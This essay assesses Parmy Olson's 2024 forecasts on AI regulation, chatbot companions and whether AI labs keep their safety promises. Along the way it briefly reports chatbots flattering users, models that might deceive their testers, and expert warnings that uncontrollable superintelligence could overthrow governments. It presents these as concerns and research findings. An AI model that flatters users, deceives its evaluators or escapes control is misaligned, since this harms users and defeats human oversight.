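Olson was more positive about Europe. She told Hendrix that the EU AI Act was "quite promising" but vague, and that even its architect had complained about the vagueness. She expected technical standards to make the act more practical over the next year and a half.

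Her main example was bias. Groups working with the EU, she said, had tested the leading models against the Act, and companies such as Google and Microsoft were "really falling down" on fairness. She probably meant COMPL-AI, a set of tests that ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow released in October 2024. Olson thought companies would have to fix this to comply. She also had the impression that the researchers who first warned about bias, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had lost some of their audience since 2023, though she said her social media feed might have given her that impression.

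Olson was less careful about dates. She wrote for the Next Big Idea Club that the Act "won't come into force till 2026" and that there were no other laws regulating AI. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its timetable set February 2025 for bans on a few uses, August 2025 for duties on makers of general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and 2 August 2026 for most of the rest. She was closer when she spoke to Hendrix, suggesting 2025 or a final deadline of August 2026, and she said he might know better.

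The claim about other laws was also wrong. China's rules on generative AI had applied since August 2023, and Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024. The United States did lack a general federal AI law.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For Google's parent company, 3 per cent of 2024 revenue would be about $10.5 billion, twice the Facebook fine. The power to restrict sales addresses Olson's objection better than a fine does, because a company can't simply pay and carry on.

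But most of the Act's rules on bias apply to "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications, and require developers to check their data for bias. The duties for general-purpose models are mostly about documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, serious risks. A chatbot's maker could meet these duties even if the chatbot did badly on a fairness test.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The rules for uses such as hiring would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into products that already have safety rules would move from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards, which Olson had expected to clear up the vagueness, were late.

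**Verdict: right about the date for the most powerful models, too hopeful about bias and standards.**

### Forecast: Musk would steer Trump towards safety

Olson gave her Keen On America interview in the week Donald Trump won the election. At the end, Keen mentioned an article suggesting that AI companies could now operate without restraint, and Olson offered what she called a contrarian view. She said Trump had hardly talked about AI during the campaign and probably didn't care much about it, which left room for somebody else to decide AI policy. She thought that person could well be Musk.

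Olson argued that Musk sometimes puts ideology before business and really fears that AI could destroy civilisation. He had ended his friendship with Larry Page over that fear. She expected Trump to scrap Joe Biden's executive order on AI and replace it with "something very similar" that would still push companies to check their models for safety. She thought the new order would also let companies go without filters for toxic content, and that chatbots would soon say "a lot of wild things".

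Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. That order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed a replacement whose stated aim was American dominance in AI. It required officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with that aim, and it set no safety tests for companies.

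Musk focused on cutting spending while in government and left at the end of May 2025. Trump had made David Sacks, a venture capitalist, his AI adviser. Olson had doubted that Vice-President JD Vance would lead on AI, but in February 2025 Vance told a summit in Paris that the administration was more interested in AI's opportunities than in its safety.

She did better on content. The January order called for AI free of "ideological bias", and another, in July 2025, told federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of political neutrality. Neither order was mainly about toxic material, but the wild remarks came anyway, most notoriously when Grok, the chatbot from Musk's own company, praised Hitler that month.

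**Olson was wrong about safety and about Musk's role, and partly right about content.** She was probably right about what Musk believed, but she wrongly assumed that he would use his influence on AI safety and stay long enough for it to have an effect.

### The state laws

Olson did not mention American states in either interview, although they went on to do much of what she wanted from the federal government. Her silence is understandable, because California's governor had vetoed an ambitious AI safety bill in September 2024, a few weeks before she spoke to Keen and Hendrix.

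California tried again with a narrower law, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

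Those audits resemble the third item on the list Altman gave Kennedy in 2023. No state has adopted the first item, a licence that a regulator can take away. Trump has also tried to stop the states' AI laws, with a December 2025 order that set up a group of government lawyers to challenge them in court.

Olson's complaint about fines also applies to New York's law, which covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of these developers.

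## Other interviews, October 2024 to October 2025: can the labs' safety promises be trusted?

When laws are weak, AI safety depends heavily on whether labs keep their promises. Olson doubted they would without outside pressure, and she didn't expect much soon. In October 2024, Becky Buckman asked her on *Just Checking In* whether a reckoning was coming for the big technology companies. Olson said she didn't really see one and thought they would "have it quite good for at least a few years", according to Metacast's transcript.

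### Her case against the promises

Olson's harshest judgement is in her written summary for the Next Big Idea Club, where she called the ethics boards that Altman and Hassabis set up "flimsy" and a "whitewash". A whitewash is deliberate, which is hard to reconcile with her repeated denials that either man was Machiavellian. The description also fits OpenAI badly. DeepMind's board met once and never got legal control of anything, but OpenAI's nonprofit board had real power and used it to fire Altman in November 2023.

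In conversation she was milder and gave more reasons. One was that product staff outnumber the people who check for harm. She told Buckman and Keyana Corliss that Google's ethics researchers were a tiny team and often sat in rooms full of product managers who mainly wanted bigger, more capable models. When the researchers objected, they got emails saying they weren't cooperative enough.

OpenAI is a stronger example. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team researching how to control superintelligent AI. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

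Secrecy was another of Olson's reasons. She wrote that OpenAI and DeepMind won't share details of their training data and methods, which makes it "almost impossible" for independent researchers to look for harm. The AI-Curious show notes list about five minutes on the same subject, under AI's "black box". "Almost impossible" is too strong, because outsiders can run the fairness tests she described to Hendrix by putting questions to a model and scoring the answers. But testers who find a bias this way can't trace it to its source without the data.

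There may also be too few independent testers. Many academics hold a second post at a company such as Google or Microsoft. By Olson's figures, the share of academic papers with ties to such companies more than tripled in a decade and reached 66 per cent in 2022.

Olson still thought oversight could work, as her remark at the SRI event about investing in safeguards implies. The Financial Times used a similar remark, "It's not uncontrollable", in the headline of its companion article to Andrew Hill's interview, and its show notes mention the importance of oversight. On *Just Checking In*, she defended lawmakers against the charge that they don't understand technology, saying they don't need to be computer scientists because they have experts working for them.

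She also praised a lawsuit by San Francisco's city attorney against websites that make deepfake pornography. It succeeded quickly, though against much smaller opponents than Google. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked visitors from California.

Show notes alone make it hard to tell whether her tone changed in 2025. Zeus Capital's notes from April mention "the lack of meaningful regulation" and concerns about bias and safety. In the Future of Life Institute's chapter list from October, "Skepticism of AI Utopia" and "The Human Cost" each run about six minutes. Prosper's *Parmy Olson, Supremacy*, an undated entry for a live talk in London, adds childhood development to these concerns. All of this is close to what she was saying in autumn 2024, so there is no good reason to think her trust in the labs had changed.

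### What she means by safety

Olson mostly worries about harm that AI already does or could do soon. Her written list of harms includes software that makes mistakes, reinforces bias, erodes trust and human agency, and invades privacy, but it doesn't include extinction. She told Hendrix she was intrigued that both founders had worried about corporate control of AI and "not about killer robots".

Buckman recalled Geoffrey Hinton putting the chance of AI killing off humanity at perhaps 30 per cent, and asked Olson whether people overstate AI's power. (In December 2024 Hinton's estimate was 10 to 20 per cent within thirty years.) "Yes and no," Olson said. She talked about the Transformer, ChatGPT and chief executives' promises of results by the next quarter, which she found ludicrous, but did not address the risk of extinction.

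Olson's hosts at London Futurists may have pressed her harder. They posted a link to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expects superintelligence soon, but the link doesn't show what Olson thought of the essay.

Olson said much more about bias. She told office workers to be somewhat skeptical of a chatbot's output, but she was more concerned about banks and law firms building these models into their procedures. She also said research had found a higher risk of bias in bigger models, which is partly right. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava et al., 2022) tested models of many sizes on more than 200 tasks. Social bias usually grew with size when a question was ambiguous, but better prompts could reduce it.

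She was less consistent about jobs. She wrote that AI would probably displace workers in entertainment, customer service and media, but said on *Just Checking In* that it might displace fewer people than expected and mostly create "a lot more noise". The interview question was about journalism, and she called her answer a gut feeling, so what she wrote is probably the better guide to her view.

### Companions

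Olson had interviewed teenagers who spent five to seven hours a day on Character.ai, where users talk to invented characters, and adults who used romantic chatbots on apps such as Replika. Some children's toys already had GPT-4 inside. She told Hendrix that these products are all incredibly agreeable, and that somebody who gets used to the perfect friend might find real people harder to relate to, because people have "hard edges".

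Hendrix had just mentioned the first lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had become attached to a Character.ai chatbot. He saw the company as an example of former Google staff dropping Google's caution. Its founders had left after Google declined to release their chatbot, and in August 2024 Google paid to hire them back. Olson had cited that deal on *Just Checking In* as one of several in which a tech giant absorbed a promising start-up.

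Olson offered her idea about agreeableness only as a guess, but later events support part of it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users too much. That October the company estimated that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same share had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, each group would be more than a million people. Character.ai stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025.

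The research is more mixed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more were lonelier and spent less time with others, though lonely people may simply use chatbots more. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3 per cent said it had stopped them thinking about suicide. The students had chosen the app and were reporting on themselves, so the figure is weak evidence of cause, but it suggests that companions help some users. Olson didn't discuss that possibility with Hendrix.

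### Stochastic parrots

Olson's main example of a company failing to tolerate its own critics is Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell. They wrote the disputed paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Angelina McMillan-Major. It argues that a language model strings words together by how often they occur together, without reference to their meaning, and that readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust the result.

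"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that a bigger dataset doesn't cure bias, because some people write far more of the internet than others. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two-thirds of American Reddit users were men. The paper also warned about misinformation and the energy used in training. Olson called it "incredibly prescient", which is fair on energy and bias. The comparison of models to parrots has held up less well, since models now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

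She told Hendrix that Google fired the two women a few months after the paper came out. In fact both were gone before it appeared at a conference in March 2021. In November 2020 Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru replied with conditions for staying. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

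Google's side is missing from both interviews. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research, told staff that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that its authors had given internal reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021 and accused her of moving confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. She had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

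Missing references are a normal complaint about a draft, and an author can usually fix them, so they are a weak reason to demand that a paper be withdrawn. The conference's own reviewers also accepted the paper. The accusation against Mitchell is more serious, and outsiders can't judge it without seeing the documents. Olson concluded that anyone at Google who didn't accept "that bigger is better" was out. This is plausible for Gebru, but for Mitchell it leaves out the reason Google gave.

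### The case for putting extinction first

People who worry most about extinction could accept everything Olson says about bias and still object to her priorities. Society can notice a biased hiring tool and fix it, but might get no second chance with an AI it can't control. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument on the Carnegie Endowment's podcast in September 2025, and called for the United States, China and other countries to halt the technology together. He also made it on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, less than four weeks before Olson's episode. Developers grow AI systems by training them rather than crafting each part, he said, so they can't fully predict or control the result.

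The once-common reply that such systems are a long way off is much harder to defend now. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and recently joined its board, spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He doubts that any single current method has better than even odds of controlling it.

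Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The essay *Can Humanity Survive AI* gives the usual answer, that few people think work on long-term climate change dangerously distracts from oil spills. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because cutting fossil fuels reduces both problems, while a test for bias wouldn't catch a model that deceives its testers.

Some critics suspect that technology companies promote fear of an AI catastrophe to make their products look powerful. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech* points out that most major technology executives dismiss or play down the risk. The warnings come from the heads of specialised labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. That weakens the conspiracy theory, although these lab heads also benefit when people think their technology is powerful.

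If Christiano is even roughly right, Olson's priorities are in the wrong order for 2026. Her argument about control then becomes more important, because sincere fear of disaster has done little to slow the labs. Sebastian Mallaby told Mounk that DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a safety lecture, and that Musk started xAI after years of saying publicly that existential risk terrified him.

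The two camps also overlap more than their arguments suggest. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter warning that the dangers of advanced AI ranged from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction (Burga 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). They said that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The Future of Life Institute, which exists to prevent catastrophes, has devoted several podcast episodes in 2026 to people's attachment to chatbots.

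### OpenAI's board

The board's attempt to remove Altman is the best test so far of whether a nonprofit can control an AI lab. Olson had already handed in her book when the news broke, and she added about 5,000 words in a few days. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. The board gave way, and he was back in charge within five days. Olson thought the staff would never have gone, and she called their threat "the biggest bluff of all time".

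Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, explains the revolt more simply. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, she points out that the employees all had an interest in the for-profit company, so hardly anyone was left to stand up for the nonprofit. This supports Olson's view that money weakens good intentions, without assuming that anyone meant harm.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would give up control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different restructuring on 28 October, two weeks after Olson's last podcast on the list came out. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the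 shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft got about 27 per cent. The restructuring also removed the old limit on investors' profits.

Olson's distrust was partly justified. OpenAI gave up a promise that had once set it apart, and the two boards started out with nearly the same members, so it's hard to imagine one overruling the other. But the attorneys general made OpenAI keep a safety committee that can stop a model's release. The nonprofit probably kept its control because public officials insisted on it, which is the sort of outside pressure Olson wanted.

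### Dismissals and examiners

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

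The dispute looks a lot like Mitchell's. In both cases a company alleged that people whose job was to find problems had mishandled information, and outsiders can't see the evidence. OpenAI may be telling the truth. But the three wrote that they feared its messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, which could happen whatever the real reason for the dismissals was.

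*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) describes another protest. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years training models there and at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that he could be so definite "after six weeks on the job", presumably meaning his time at Anthropic. But Coxon was judging both companies and had three years' experience to draw on.

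Some evidence from the same autumn points the other way. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential material and ask for delays.

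This goes well beyond anything Olson described in 2024 and does address her complaint about secrecy. But the companies chose to let these examiners in, whereas a bank can't refuse its regulator. The examiners also look mainly for extreme risks. METR is best known for measuring what models can do by themselves and Apollo for testing whether models deceive people, and neither specialises in teenagers' attachment to chatbots.

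Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the best counterexample to Olson's claim that money always wins. The trust elects a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares. It has lasted through several years of very large fundraising and remains in the structure described in Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended. On almost all other matters, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote.

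That protects Anthropic from its shareholders better than anything DeepMind or OpenAI managed, but it leaves a lot of power with the founders, and it hasn't held the company to every promise. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central pledge of its 2023 safety policy, which was to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that pausing alone while competitors carried on would make nobody safer. The trust has not yet publicly overruled management on safety, so nobody knows whether it would do better than OpenAI's board did in 2023.
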